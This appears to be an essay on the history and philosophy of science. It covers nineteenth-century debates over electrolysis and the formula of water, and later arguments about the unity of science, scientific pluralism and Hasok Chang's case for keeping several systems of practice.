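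Faraday objected most to the idea that the metal poles pull a substance apart by attraction. He soaked a seventy-foot string in a solution of sodium sulphate, hung it from silk and sent electricity from a friction machine through it. Acid appeared at one end and alkali at the other, in the same amounts as over a short distance. He then removed the metal contacts, leaving about half an inch of air between the moist test papers and the needle points that supplied the electricity. The papers still showed acid and alkali at their tips.

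He also found a mistake in Grotthuss's mechanics. Grotthuss had said that the pull of each pole weakens with the square of the distance, and that a molecule anywhere between the poles therefore feels a constant force. But if the poles are a distance L apart, the combined force on a molecule at distance x from one of them is proportional to

1/x² + 1/(L − x)²

At the midpoint this comes to 8/L², while a tenth of the way along it is about 101/L², nearly thirteen times as much. Faraday's measurements showed equal action everywhere along a uniform conductor. Grotthuss was therefore right that the action was equal, but this counted against his theory.

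Faraday placed the cause inside the liquid, where the current acted on the particles, and thought that the current expelled the separated parts at the ends. He also found that a given quantity of electricity always does the same amount of chemical work, whatever its source. In an 1834 paper reproduced by Oregon State University's *Faraday & Electrochemistry from 1834*, he restated this result but declined to give any new opinion on what a current is. Many other scientists did not accept his theory, but they could still use his law. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius, for instance, thought that chance collisions would produce every possible combination of the atoms. Water would then contain H₂O, HO, HO₂ and other combinations, along with some loose hydrogen and oxygen.

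John Frederic Daniell, a London chemist, came to doubt that the current always acted on the water. Chang, Duncan and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Electrolysis*, describe an experiment he did in 1839. He passed a current through strong salt water, using platinum for the negative pole and tin for the positive one. Hydrogen came off at the platinum, but no oxygen came off at the tin. Instead the tin dissolved, in an amount chemically equivalent to the hydrogen. Daniell concluded that the current had split the salt, sodium chloride. The chlorine had combined with the tin, and the sodium had reacted with water and released hydrogen.

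His successor, William Allen Miller, applied this to water in general. Even a hundred battery cells hardly decompose pure water, but a few drops of acid or salt solution make it decompose readily. With sodium sulphate as the salt, Miller's account in 1867 was:

- The current splits the salt: 2Na₂SO₄ → 2Na₂ + 2SO₄
- The sodium attacks water: 2Na₂ + 4H₂O → 4NaOH + 2H₂
- The sulphate attacks water: 2SO₄ + 2H₂O → 2H₂SO₄ + O₂

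The alkali and acid then combine to re-form the salt and four molecules of water. Since the reactions at the poles used six molecules of water, the net loss is two, which have become hydrogen and oxygen. Each gas forms at its own pole, though the parts of the salt still have to move to the poles.

In 1887 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published a theory that made these extra steps seem unnecessary. He held that some water has already split into charged particles, called ions, before anyone connects a battery. The negative pole takes up hydrogen ions (H⁺) and the positive pole takes up hydroxyl ions (OH⁻), so the two gases need not come from the same molecule. When Arrhenius first told his professor, Per Cleve, about the theory, Cleve said it was very interesting and then said goodbye. He later explained that scientists proposed many theories and nearly all soon disappeared, so he expected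 this one to do the same. A century later, Laudan would make a stronger form of this argument, using once firmly established theories. Cleve's prediction was wrong, and by about 1900 the ionic theory had ended the main dispute.

Textbooks still differ on where the gases come from. Chang, Duncan and colleagues found four accounts in 104 English-language chemistry textbooks. Most of the books for younger pupils that cover the question start with ions already in the water, while most of the university books describe the current breaking up whole molecules. Some of this disagreement would disappear if the books gave the water's acidity, since acid supplies plenty of hydrogen ions.

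Chang thinks nineteenth-century electrochemists were right not to settle on one theory. Their progress supports him, since Faraday found his law and Daniell invented a better battery while the theoretical question was still open. But the disagreement was narrower than the one over phlogiston. None of the theories in Faraday's survey treated water as an element, so their supporters disagreed about the mechanism of electrolysis rather than the basic chemistry. A convergent realist can also point out that the electrochemists eventually agreed.

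Part of Grotthuss's explanation survived as well. Morton-Collings and Compton say that chemists accepted his memoir with little criticism but that it had limited influence until Wilhelm Ostwald republished his work in the early twentieth century. In 1905 Heinrich Danneel used the exchange of partners to explain why hydrogen ions move unusually fast through water, and students still learn this explanation. A realist may see this as a true part of an old theory outlasting the rest. A pluralist may reply that chemists found a new use for it only because someone had gone back to old work.

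### Why weighing could not settle the formula

In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton proposed that each element consists of atoms with their own characteristic weight. Chemists who accepted both this and Lavoisier's account of water now had to find out how many atoms of each kind a water molecule contains. In rounded modern figures, 1 gram of hydrogen combines with 8 grams of oxygen. Let a hydrogen atom weigh 1 and an oxygen atom weigh a, and suppose that a water molecule has n hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Then

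a / n = 8, so a = 8n

Oxygen's atomic weight is 8 if water is HO and 16 if water is H₂O. Chemists therefore needed the formula to find the atomic weight, but they also needed the atomic weight to find the formula. Dalton avoided this circularity with a rule of simplicity. He knew of only one compound of hydrogen and oxygen, so he assumed that it had one atom of each, although he briefly admitted that water might be H₂O.

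More careful weighing would not have settled the formula of water. In *HO or H₂O?* (2012), another chapter of his book, Chang suggests halving any one of today's atomic weights and doubling the number of that element's atoms in every formula. If oxygen weighs 8 instead of 16, water becomes H₂O₂ and carbon dioxide becomes CO₄, and every calculated weight stays the same.

Gases provided a second kind of evidence. The French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that they combine in simple ratios by volume. Two litres of hydrogen and one litre of oxygen, for example, make two litres of steam, measured at the same temperature and pressure. Since the oxygen weighs 8 times as much as the hydrogen but fills half the space, it is 16 times as dense. The Italian physicist Amedeo Avogadro assumed that equal volumes of all gases contain the same number of particles. If so, an oxygen particle weighs 16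 times as much as a hydrogen particle, and water contains two hydrogen particles for each oxygen particle.

The volume of the steam raised a difficulty. Let N be the number of particles in a litre. If the particles of hydrogen and oxygen are single atoms, then

2N H + N O → N H₂O

which gives only one litre of steam. The experiment gives two, and so 2N particles of steam, each of which must contain some oxygen. There are only N oxygen atoms to go round, so each would have to split in half. Avogadro kept his assumption and changed the gases instead. He proposed that their particles are pairs of atoms:

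2N H₂ + N O₂ → 2N H₂O

This gives two litres. In his own reasoning, the gases first formed a double molecule, H₄O₂, which then split into two.

Dalton could keep HO by rejecting the assumption that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles. If two litres of hydrogen contain 2N atoms, one litre of oxygen must also contain 2N atoms, packed twice as closely. They form 2N particles of HO, which fill two litres at N per litre. This explains the volumes without assuming any pairs of atoms. Dalton said that he too had once had a "confused idea" that the particles of all gases were the same size, but had given it up.

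Many chemists found Avogadro's pairs arbitrary, because they saw no reason why two hydrogen atoms could stick together but not three or more. When the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of vapours, his results seemed to require four atoms in a molecule of phosphorus and six in one of sulphur. Chemists who worked with batteries had a stronger objection. They thought atoms combined because they had opposite charges, as in Grotthuss's chain. Two hydrogen atoms would both be positive and two oxygen atoms both negative, so the atoms in each pair should repel each other.

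Chemists therefore used several sets of atomic weights. Chang compares some of them:

| Chemist | Oxygen | Silver | Water | Silver oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Gmelin | 8 | 108 | HO | AgO |
| Jöns Jacob Berzelius (1826) | 16 | 216 | H₂O | AgO |
| Charles Gerhardt | 16 | 108 | H₄O₂ | Ag₂O |

Every row sets the weight of hydrogen at 1. Every row also gives 8 parts of oxygen to 1 of hydrogen by weight in water, and 13.5 parts of silver to 1 of oxygen in silver oxide. Berzelius, one of the leading chemists of the time, was using H₂O by 1826, although LibreTexts' *Hydrogen Oxygen and Water* tells students that the best chemists thought water was HO for 58 years after Dalton proposed his theory.

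### Five ways of doing atomic chemistry

Chang argues that these chemists differed in what they wanted to know as well as in their atomic weights. He sorts their work into five systems of practice:

| System | Aim | Main activity | Strengths | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-only | Find the composition of each substance by weight | Chemical analysis | Assumes little about atoms beyond their weights | Leaves reactions unexplained; needs a further rule to fix formulas |
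| Electrochemical dualistic | Explain why substances react | Splitting compounds with a battery and ranking elements by the pole where they appear | Explains reactions by electrical attraction | Cannot explain molecules of two like atoms |
| Physical volume–weight | Find the real make-up of atoms and molecules | Combining the weights and volumes of gases | Gives H₂O, H₂ and O₂ from one main assumption | Does not explain why like atoms pair |
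| Substitution–type | Classify organic compounds | Replacing one part of a molecule with another | Ties formulas to reactions that chemists can carry out | Often says nothing about the real arrangement of atoms |
| Geometric–structural | Find the arrangement of atoms in space | Working out structures, often with ideas from the study of crystals | Takes up a question that many type chemists avoided | Does not explain how bonds form or break |

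The systems resemble Kuhn's paradigms, since each had its own problems and methods, but they existed side by side for decades. Kuhn expected a mature science to have only one paradigm, so this coexistence is a problem for his account, though less of one if the systems were not really separate. In *Hasok Chang*, a review of Chang's book, Schummer (2013) finds the division into five exaggerated and notes that Chang himself calls the systems "contemporary fictions". Berzelius, for example, was the leading dualist, but he also compared the weights of gas volumes and did a great deal to establish atomic weights. Working in three systems at once makes him look more like someone using several methods than a member of a rival community.

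### The agreement of the 1860s

Organic chemists found a way to count atoms by replacing them one at a time. The English chemist Alexander Williamson showed how alcohol and ether could both be built on the pattern of water. He used ethyl (C₂H₅), a group of atoms that passes through many reactions as a unit:

- Water: H–O–H
- Alcohol: C₂H₅–O–H
- Ether: C₂H₅–O–C₂H₅

Replacing one hydrogen atom of water with ethyl gives alcohol, and replacing the other gives ether. If a water molecule had only one hydrogen atom, the second replacement would be impossible. Chemists then described atoms by their valency, the number of links each can form, which is one for hydrogen and two for oxygen. By the 1860s this idea had helped them combine the last three systems in the table, and they agreed on H₂O, with an atomic weight of 16 for oxygen. Many histories credit Stanislao Cannizzaro, who revived Avogadro's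 ideas and argued for them at a congress in Karlsruhe in 1860. Chang thinks counting atoms by substitution mattered more.

For a convergent realist, this is a clear success. Gas volumes and substitution are very different kinds of evidence, and both led to the same formula. Chemists who had worked with different aims and different atomic weights came to agree on it, and later chemists have kept it. Schummer, who is sympathetic to Chang, also says that competition between the systems led to a converging and successful approach.

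Chang replies that chemists reached agreement partly by giving up some of their aims. The new structural chemistry could show which atoms were linked in a molecule, but organic chemists stopped asking why the links formed or broke, which had been the dualists' main question. Many electrochemists kept studying electrical attraction and later joined researchers in thermodynamics and the kinetic theory to found physical chemistry. On this account, a new set of specialities, each with its own limits, replaced the old systems, rather than a single unified chemistry.

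Chemists who agreed on the formula still disagreed about whether atoms exist. August Kekulé thought the question belonged to metaphysics and mattered little to chemists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Chemistry*, the reality of chemical atoms remained controversial until the beginning of the twentieth century. Needham (2004) argues in *When did atoms begin to do any explanatory work in chemistry?* that some of the critics had good reasons, since it was unclear at the time whether atoms explained anything in chemistry. Chalmers (2013), in *Hasok Chang*, another review of Chang's book, dates atomism's entry into science to the early twentieth century.

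These doubts limit what the agreement can prove about atoms, but they do not make H₂O a poor choice of formula. The abstract of Chang's book describes the consensus in all three episodes, over phlogiston, electrolysis and atomic chemistry, as "unjustified or at least premature". That is hard to accept for H₂O, because Chang himself credits the agreement to good methods of counting atoms. His point about lost aims is stronger, because chemists needed quantum mechanics to explain bonding, and quantum mechanics came from work quite separate from structural chemistry. Yet the molecule whose bonds it explained was still H₂O, and the pairs the dualists had thought impossible, H₂ and O₂, turned out to be real.

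## From the unity of science to the pluralist stance, 1978–2006

Quantum mechanics' success in explaining the bonds in a water molecule raised the question of whether chemistry would turn out to be a branch of physics, and whether biology, psychology and economics would follow. In the 1950s and early 1960s, many philosophers of science expected roughly this. By 2006 far fewer did, and some argued that a science could be sound even if it had several accounts of its subject.

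### What the unity of science was for

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the 1920s and 1930s, started the unity of science movement. Otto Neurath, one of the movement's chief organisers, wanted chemists, biologists and sociologists to share a language so that they could combine their knowledge to solve practical problems. For example, people fighting a forest fire need to know how wood burns, how the forest grows and what the local inhabitants will do. Neurath did not think anyone could work out beforehand how these sciences would fit together.

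In 1938 Rudolf Carnap argued that scientists could trace all their terms back to words for the observable properties of things. This shared vocabulary would at least let biologists and physicists compare their laws. Carnap left open whether the laws of biology would ever follow from those of physics, because nobody could yet derive them or had proved that it was impossible.

After the war, philosophers sought a stronger unity of science. In 1961, Ernest Nagel explained how one science could absorb another using bridge laws, which connect the terms of the two. Suppose economists have a law that events of kind A lead to events of kind B. To derive it from physics, they need a bridge law that matches A with a physical kind P, another that matches B with a physical kind Q, and a law of physics that P leads to Q.

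Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that such bridge laws rarely exist. Economists have laws about payments, for example, but people pay with coins, banknotes, strings of shells and signatures on cheques. The bridge law would have to read

payment ↔ P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or …

and no law of physics is about a jumble like that. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, but he thought that the physical descriptions of different payments "have nothing in common". A reductionist can reply that physics might explain coins and cheques separately. That may be so, but the economist's law covers both, and it would be missing from the result.

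### Suppes's address of 1978

Nagel's former student Patrick Suppes brought the doubts together in his presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, *The Plurality of Science* (Suppes 1981), which denied that the sciences were coming to share a language, a subject matter or a method. His daughter, a doctoral student in neurophysiology, had given him a subscription to a journal meant to explain the field to outsiders. After several attempts he decided that only people in neighbouring fields could read it. He thought experimental work was even harder to follow than theory, and that experts in one discipline generally couldn't read another's handbooks of experimental method. He welcomed the variety of scientific languages and compared it to the variety of political views in a democracy.

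Unreadable journals are weak evidence, since two specialists can use different jargon for things that fit together. Suppes's argument about subject matter is better. Computers built from vacuum tubes and from semiconductors are physically very different but can run the same program, so we learn little about what the program does from the physics of either machine. Suppes also thought that chemists could never calculate their results directly from quantum mechanics, just as a chess player could never look ahead to every possible move. Chemists now calculate the properties of many molecules by approximation, so chemistry and quantum mechanics are less separate than he expected.

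He also attacked the idea that better theories must be approaching a final one. Even if each theory improves on the last, he pointed out, the series may have no limit, just as the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … rise without limit. This is correct, but the series 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … also rises, and it approaches 1. Scientists who know only that their theories have improved so far cannot tell which kind of series they are in.

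### Dupré on species and Cartwright on laws

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suppes's programme grew into what philosophers call the Stanford School, whose members included John Dupré, Nancy Cartwright and Peter Galison.

Dupré's best-known argument concerns species. Some biologists group organisms by whether they can interbreed, others by common descent, and others by their role in an ecosystem. The first criterion is hard to apply to bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, and to dinosaurs, whose breeding nobody can observe. Dupré concluded that biologists have several correct ways of dividing up living things, and that cooks and gardeners have others. In *Metaphysical Disorder and Scientific Disunity*, he applies the idea to himself. He is a human, a primate, a male and a philosophy professor. All of these are real kinds, but none is the one kind to which he belongs.

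Dupré calls this view promiscuous realism. Despite its name, it need not imply that any classification will do. Zoologists can learn a great deal about tigers and chemists about gold, but nobody will learn much by studying the class of things that are either gold or tigers. He also insists that there is good and bad science. In his view, people's goals determine which of the many real kinds they study, but what they find out about those kinds can still be objectively true or false.

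Cartwright raised a similar doubt about laws. Newton's laws predict the motion of a weight on a spring in a laboratory extremely well, but nobody can calculate where a banknote blowing across a city square will land, an example she borrowed from Neurath. Most people assume that the laws apply just as strictly to the banknote, but Cartwright regards this as an article of faith. She describes the world as "dappled", with some orderly patches, many of them built by scientists, and other parts that may follow no precise law. Dupré argues similarly that he can predict exactly what will happen if he shuts a hungry fox in a small enclosure with a rabbit, but that nobody would infer from this that precise laws govern the ecology of the Amazon rainforest.

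A physicist can answer that the banknote's path is merely hard to calculate, and that physicists' predictions improve as they simplify the conditions. Cartwright can agree that the predictions improve, but she and the physicist disagree about whether success in simple conditions is evidence about complicated ones.

### Trading zones

In 1997 Galison, a historian of physics, proposed an explanation of how scientists in different fields can work together even if they share neither a theory nor a language. He described trading zones, in which groups "hammer out a local coordination" while still disagreeing about much else. The idea came from anthropology. Two peoples can trade goods that mean quite different things to each of them by using a pidgin, a simplified language they develop for the purpose.

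One of his examples is the wartime work on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where physicists had to cooperate with radio engineers. The physicists described microwaves in a metal tube with Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields. The engineers were used to circuits and wanted to know what output a component would produce for a given input. The theoretical physicist Julian Schwinger calculated the fields and then restated the results as equivalent circuits, in which an obstacle in the tube behaves like a familiar electrical component. Engineers could use these circuits in their designs without solving the field equations.

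Galison also discussed mass, Kuhn's main example of a word whose meaning changed. In the first decade of the twentieth century, Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein had different theories of the electron and of why its mass should depend on its speed. Yet all three accepted that the same kind of experiment was relevant. Walter Kaufmann and later Alfred Bucherer measured how far electric and magnetic fields deflected fast electrons, and the theorists could use these measurements without agreeing on what mass was.

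A convergent realist will point out that physicists eventually sided with Einstein, but trading does not always end in agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evolutionary game theory, where researchers from different fields exchanged ideas productively while their fields kept developing separate concepts and explanations.

### Five claims and a stance

By the early 2000s there were many pluralist arguments but no common statement of the position. Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters tried to provide one in their introduction to *Scientific Pluralism* (2006), a collection of essays. They began with the view they opposed. Ross quotes their definition of monism, which has five parts:

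1. The ultimate aim of a science is a single, complete account of the world, or of its own part of the world, based on one set of fundamental principles.
2. The world is such that, at least in principle, an account of this kind can describe or explain it completely.
3. There are methods, at least in principle, that will produce the account if scientists follow them correctly.
4. Scientists should accept or reject methods according to whether they can produce it.
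5. Scientists should judge theories and models largely by how close they come to it.

The first claim is about "a science", so a monist need not think that everything reduces to physics. Someone who expects biology to have its own complete and final theory is also a monist.

The editors hold only that there are "no definitive arguments for monism" and that having many approaches is not necessarily a deficiency, which is more cautious than flatly denying the five claims. They do not assert that the world is too disorderly for a single account, since that would also settle in advance what scientists will find. They therefore call their pluralism a stance, a way of approaching the sciences that assumes neither that several accounts must eventually give way to one nor that they never will. The philosopher of biology David Hull, reviewing the volume, quotes their general thesis that one has to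 look at the results of research on a part of the world to find out whether it needs several accounts. Research might show, for example, that one account is enough for chemical elements but that human behaviour needs several.

The editors do have one general argument, which is about representation. A representation must leave something out, or it would be a duplicate. A road map and a geological map of the same county can therefore both be correct. Monists accept this but add that one could always combine the correct maps into one larger map. The editors deny that this is guaranteed. Scientists who explain an event have to decide which of its causes to include, and the simplifications that make one explanation work may contradict those of another.

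### How to divide the causes of behaviour

Longino's own essay in the volume deals with research on human behaviour, including aggression. Her *How Values Can Be Good for Science* sets out the problem in general terms. To find out what genes contribute to an organism's development, researchers hold its environment constant, so they learn nothing about what the environment contributes. Researchers who study the environment have the opposite problem.

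Suppose that children in a town differ in how aggressive they are. Classical behaviour geneticists measure the spread of the differences by their variance, V, and divide it into a part that goes with genetic differences and a part that goes with everything else. In the simplest model,

V(total) = V(genes) + V(environment)

heritability = V(genes) / V(total)

If the genetic part is 4 and the environmental part is 6, the heritability is 4/10, or 0.4. If the town's homes and schools then become much more alike, so that the environmental part falls to 1, the heritability rises to 4/5, or 0.8, although nobody's genes have changed. Heritability describes differences within one population in one set of conditions. It doesn't identify which genes are involved, or which features of a home or school make a child aggressive.

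A researcher who studies families wants to know exactly that. She compares children whose parents treat them differently, and would like the children's genes to be as similar as possible, or at least evenly spread between her groups. The differences that the geneticist set out to measure are a nuisance to her. The main approaches divide the work roughly as follows:

| Approach | What researchers look for | What they mostly leave out |
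|---|---|---|
| Classical behaviour genetics | Similarities in behaviour between relatives | Which genes matter, and what in the environment does |
| Molecular behaviour genetics | Links between particular genes and behaviour | Differences in upbringing and social conditions |
| Neurobiology | Links between behaviour and the structure or chemistry of the brain | How the brains came to differ |
| Social and family research | Effects of parents, schools and neighbourhoods | Genetic differences between the children |

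Longino concludes that these approaches are incommensurable in a narrow sense. Each divides up the possible causes in its own way and counts different things as data, so it makes no sense to ask which fits the data best. Yet each can reveal regularities that the others cannot. According to *Studying Human Behavior* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she adds in her 2013 book that researchers also define and measure the behaviour itself in different ways. One study of aggression might count criminal convictions, while another might use teachers' ratings.

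Longino's conclusion is stronger than the example requires. Researchers can measure genes and upbringing in the same study. In 2002 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues reported on several hundred men from Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had followed since birth. Men who were maltreated as children were more likely to become antisocial if they had a particular form of one gene. A study like this combines causes that the table separates. Longino can reply that it combines only one gene with one kind of experience and leaves the other possible causes separate. That is true, but one would expect a fuller account to begin this way.

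Longino thinks social values help keep the approaches going. Supporters of environmental research have accused behaviour geneticists of encouraging racism and sexism, and the geneticists have called their critics fuzzy-headed liberals with a taste for social engineering. Longino regards both descriptions as caricatures, but she does not want scientists to purge their work of values. If a well-supported theory has harmful social consequences, she recommends developing an equally well-supported alternative. When some researchers attributed group differences in test scores to heredity, for example, the psychologist Claude Steele explored whether anxiety about the test lowered some people's performance. Two or three alternatives may be enough, and she grants that researchers cannot always wait for them. Engineers who store nuclear waste, for instance, need a firm estimate of how long the container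 will last.

### Genes and the evolution of sex

Waters's essay is about the place of genes in biology. Geneticists explain a great deal by tracing a difference between organisms to a difference in a gene. For example, a fruit fly with one form of a gene has red eyes, and a fly with another form has white ones. Critics object that this leaves out the rest of the cell, the body and the environment, all of which a fly needs to have eyes at all. Some of them want to replace gene-centred biology with developmental systems theory, which treats all these influences together. Waters thinks the critics and the more enthusiastic geneticists both wrongly assume that a successful approach has to be complete. In his view, this leads the geneticists to exaggerate what genes do and the critics to underrate what geneticists have found.

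This is sensible advice, but it does not rule out monism. In his review of the volume, Ed Brandon (2007) objected that a more comprehensive theory could incorporate the geneticists' results. He thought Waters had shown that biologists need several methods of investigation, which is compatible with a single complete account of how organisms develop.

Brandon had the same reaction to Carla Fehr's essay on why sexual reproduction exists. An organism that reproduces without a mate can pass on all its genes, so sex needs some compensating advantage. Fehr compares three proposals:

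- Mixing genes makes offspring different from their parents, so they can keep ahead of parasites that have adapted to the parents. Biologists call this the Red Queen explanation.
- An asexual population sometimes loses its least mutated line and can't get it back, so harmful mutations accumulate. Sex can recreate the lost combination. This process is known as Muller's ratchet.
- The cell division that produces eggs and sperm gives organisms an opportunity to repair damaged DNA.

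Fehr argues that these explanations work at different levels and obscure one another. Individual variation is essential to the first, for example, but the third leaves it out. Brandon answers that leaving something out is not the same as obscuring it. His argument is stronger, because Fehr herself says that repair can account for the special cell division and parasites for the mixing of genes between individuals. These sound like two parts of one explanation. On her account, though, the combination will vary between groups of organisms, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single theory of sex.

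### Temporary, integrative and permanent plurality

Pluralists disagree about how long several accounts of the same phenomenon should coexist. On the most modest view, they should do so only until scientists know which is right. For example, astronomers have proposed that the moon formed from the debris of a giant collision, that it formed alongside the earth, and that the earth captured it. At most one of these can be the main explanation. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community does well to divide its members among rival lines of research until one succeeds. He also held then that all true statements in one theory must be translatable into another. By 2011 he had moved closer to the pluralists, and wrote that rival traditions might go on improving indefinitely without fully converging.

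Sandra Mitchell thinks that many accounts are partial and that scientists should combine them case by case. Her main example is the division of labour among social insects. Young honeybee workers clean the hive and feed the brood, while older ones forage. Biologists have explained this by natural selection, by hormones and by self-organisation, in which order emerges from simple interactions without a plan. *Why integrative pluralism?* explains that each model describes what a single cause would do if nothing interfered. The models do not contradict one another as idealisations, but several causes operate at once in a real hive, so explaining what happens there requires combining the models.

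Some causes combine by a fixed rule, as when physicists add gravitational and electromagnetic forces. Other causes affect one another, and there is no general rule for combining them. Biologists who modelled the fish of Lake Erie had to include phosphorus, sunlight, zebra mussels and dozens of other factors, and their way of combining them may not work for another lake. The mix of causes also varies between species. Some self-organisation models of the hive depend on genetic differences among the workers, which are large in honeybees and slight in most ants. Mitchell therefore expects one true explanation for honeybees and another for leaf-cutting ants, but no single theory of the division of labour.

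Kellert, Longino and Waters regard both Kitcher's early view and Mitchell's as mild forms of monism, because each assumes that the accounts will eventually fit together. Longino allows that several accounts of one process may all be correct and yet never be reconciled, and she thinks this especially likely for complex processes such as human behaviour. Mitchell's view is the most convincing of the three as a description of current biology, because it explains both why biologists keep many models and why they argue about which ones apply to a particular hive.

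### Is anyone a monist?

The philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy has objected that hardly any philosopher of science now openly defends the monism these arguments attack, the view that the world has one fundamental structure from which all other truths follow. This monism also differs from the Vienna Circle's programme, which was mainly about language and cooperation. Neurath and Carnap did not make the reduction of all theories or a complete description of each phenomenon a central aim.

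She is right about the Vienna Circle, but less clearly about everyone else. Brandon, writing in 2007, thought most philosophers were monists. More recently, Tuomas Tahko has defended a modest unity of science, which he thinks is compatible with much pluralism. Hull observed that scientists tend to be monists, at least about their own favourite hypotheses. If Hull is right, the stance is useful mainly as advice to people such as Waters's geneticists and their critics, who may never have thought of themselves as monists.

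Ruphy's second objection is harder to answer. Pluralists often explain the variety of accounts by the complexity of the world, and she thinks this commits them to a view about the world that they have not justified. As Ross describes, she tests the idea on models of the Milky Way. Astronomers cannot photograph our galaxy from outside, so they reconstruct its shape with computer models. Two leading models fit the data extremely well but differ on the galaxy's main parts, so one may have a spiral arm where the other has none. Ronald Giere had argued in the 2006 volume that different instruments give compatible perspectives on the galaxy, just as a colour-blind person and a person with full colour vision see the same rug differently. Ruphy replies that the galaxy either has the arm or lacks it. She concludes that the models describe hypothetical galaxies that resemble ours in some respects,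 and are not reliable guides to its actual structure. On this reading, the models can coexist because astronomers have claimed less for them, not because the world is complex.

### Unfinished work

Monists explain all these cases more simply, as unfinished work. Chemists used several formulas for water in the 1840s but had generally settled on one by the 1870s. On this view, researchers who study behaviour may just be at an earlier stage.

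Mitchell (2003), in *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism*, replies that many sciences have matured without reducing the number of their models. She thinks the number depends on the subject. There are more rival models of insect societies than of chemical bonding, and still more of human societies. But a monist would expect the same pattern, since the sciences of complicated subjects take longer to complete. Dupré concedes that no amount of evidence about the present variety of science can rule out that most sciences are immature, and thinks only a more abstract philosophical argument could.

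This is awkward for the editors, who wanted research to decide how many accounts each subject needs. Research can show that several accounts are working well now, or that two have merged, but it can hardly show that two will never merge. The editors are partly protected because they claim only that plurality is not necessarily a fault, and because a monist who expects a future merger has no evidence for it either. Longino also argues that the practical advice is the same whether or not there is only one correct theory, since even if there is, scientists can be confident that they have found it only after testing it against serious alternatives.

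Hull doubted that there are many serious alternatives to test. He thought respectable rivals were very hard to find in the two fields he knew best, evolutionary theory and the classification of organisms. He pointed out that Fehr mentions more than twenty explanations of sex but examines only three. He also predicted that science would slow down noticeably if philosophers persuaded scientists to become pluralists.

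Ross raises the opposite worry, that pluralists cannot say when two accounts really conflict. If accounts never conflict, pluralism is hard to distinguish from relativism. Longino's safeguard is to count a community's claims as knowledge only if the community provides places for criticism, responds to it, judges by public standards and gives qualified people a roughly equal hearing. Ross objects that each community will interpret these conditions by its own standards, so they can't serve as a neutral test. The objection has some force where two communities never meet, but less for behaviour geneticists and family researchers, who read and attack one another's work and often have to answer the same critics.

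Although Hull had doubts about the number of serious rivals, he thought the volume understated the value of variety. Waters had written that scientists must be "tolerant of diversity", and Hull replied that diversity deserves more than tolerance. Chang later made a similar complaint and argued that scientists should deliberately cultivate several systems.

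## Chang's case for keeping several systems, 2012–2022

In his 2012 book on water, Hasok Chang called his position "active normative epistemic pluralism".

Chang's pluralism is a commitment to maintaining several systems of practice in each field. It is epistemic because it concerns knowledge. Dupré had argued that the world has no single order, but a chemist who believes it has one can still accept Chang's argument of 2012. The position is also normative, because it is about what scientists ought to do. Kellert, Longino and Waters wanted research to decide how many accounts each subject needs, whereas Chang recommends having several in every field. Córdoba (2016) calls this pluralism ideological, which is fair in the sense that it is a programme for changing science.

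Active pluralists develop unfashionable research as well as tolerate it. Chang wants historians and philosophers to revive abandoned work and extend it, and he has done some of this himself. In an 1806 paper by the forgotten Charles Sylvester, he found instructions for growing a tree of silver. He put a copper wire into a thin layer of silver nitrate solution. Chemists have known for centuries that silver will coat the copper, but Chang says many are surprised today that the silver then keeps growing on itself in sharp branches.

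### Why systems and not theories

Philosophers usually compare theories, which they treat as sets of statements. Chang compares systems of practice because much of what scientists know is how to do things. His examples in *Active Knowledge* (Chang 2022) include sequencing DNA, forecasting the weather and making superconductors. A person could memorise every true statement about playing the violin or weighing a gas and still be unable to do either. Chang also complains that philosophers who look only at finished theories neglect how scientists choose problems, define terms and invent methods.

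An activity has a built-in aim. Someone striking a match is trying to light it, whether she wants to heat a test tube or burn down a house. A system of practice combines many activities and has several aims. Chang compares it to football, where a goalkeeper tries to keep the ball out, but the sport as a whole entertains people, earns money and keeps players fit. Lavoisier's chemistry aimed, among other things, to classify substances and explain their reactions.

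If two theories contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but two systems may differ because their members have different aims, and a system does not fail by not achieving an aim its members never had. Comparing systems is vaguer, however. Chang admits that his activities and systems are deliberate simplifications, and that there is no uniquely right way to divide up what scientists do. It may therefore be unclear whether a field has two systems or one system with two methods. Schummer raised this problem when he found the division of atomic chemistry into five systems exaggerated.

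### The argument in steps

Chang does not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably predict which lines of research will succeed.
2. People want many things from science, and no single aim outranks all the others.
3. Every system has limits, so no single system is likely to achieve all these aims.
4. Several systems, working separately or together, can achieve more than one.
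5. The benefits are worth the cost.
6. Scientists should therefore maintain several systems in each field.

Chang bases the first premise on Laudan's list of successful theories that scientists later gave up, and on a related argument by Kyle Stanford. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced theirs, and Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too. The fourth premise depends on seven benefits, four from toleration and three from interaction. Chang says least about the fifth premise. He recommends keeping "as many of the best systems as we can afford to maintain", but doesn't explain how to tell which are best or how many we can maintain.

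### Benefits of toleration

Toleration, for Chang, means letting several systems develop side by side. One benefit is insurance against backing the wrong theory. Suppose that doctors think a disease comes from diet with a probability of 0.7 and from an infection with a probability of 0.3. A small trial then finds that antibiotics cure it. The chance of this result was 0.8 if the cause is an infection, but only 0.1 if it is diet. By Bayes's rule, the probability of an infection is now

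(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

The theory that was less likely is now the favourite, but nobody would have run the trial if everyone had stopped working on that theory. Chang recommends watching every theory with a non-negligible probability for signs of progress. He thinks this is rational even for someone searching for the one ultimate truth.

Different systems can also be useful in different domains. An engineer designing a water main treats water as a continuous fluid. A chemist explaining why ink spreads through a glass of water treats the water as separate molecules moving at random. Taken literally, the two descriptions contradict each other, but each works well where the other would be useless or far too slow. Few monists would object to keeping both, since physicists can explain why huge numbers of molecules flow like a continuous fluid.

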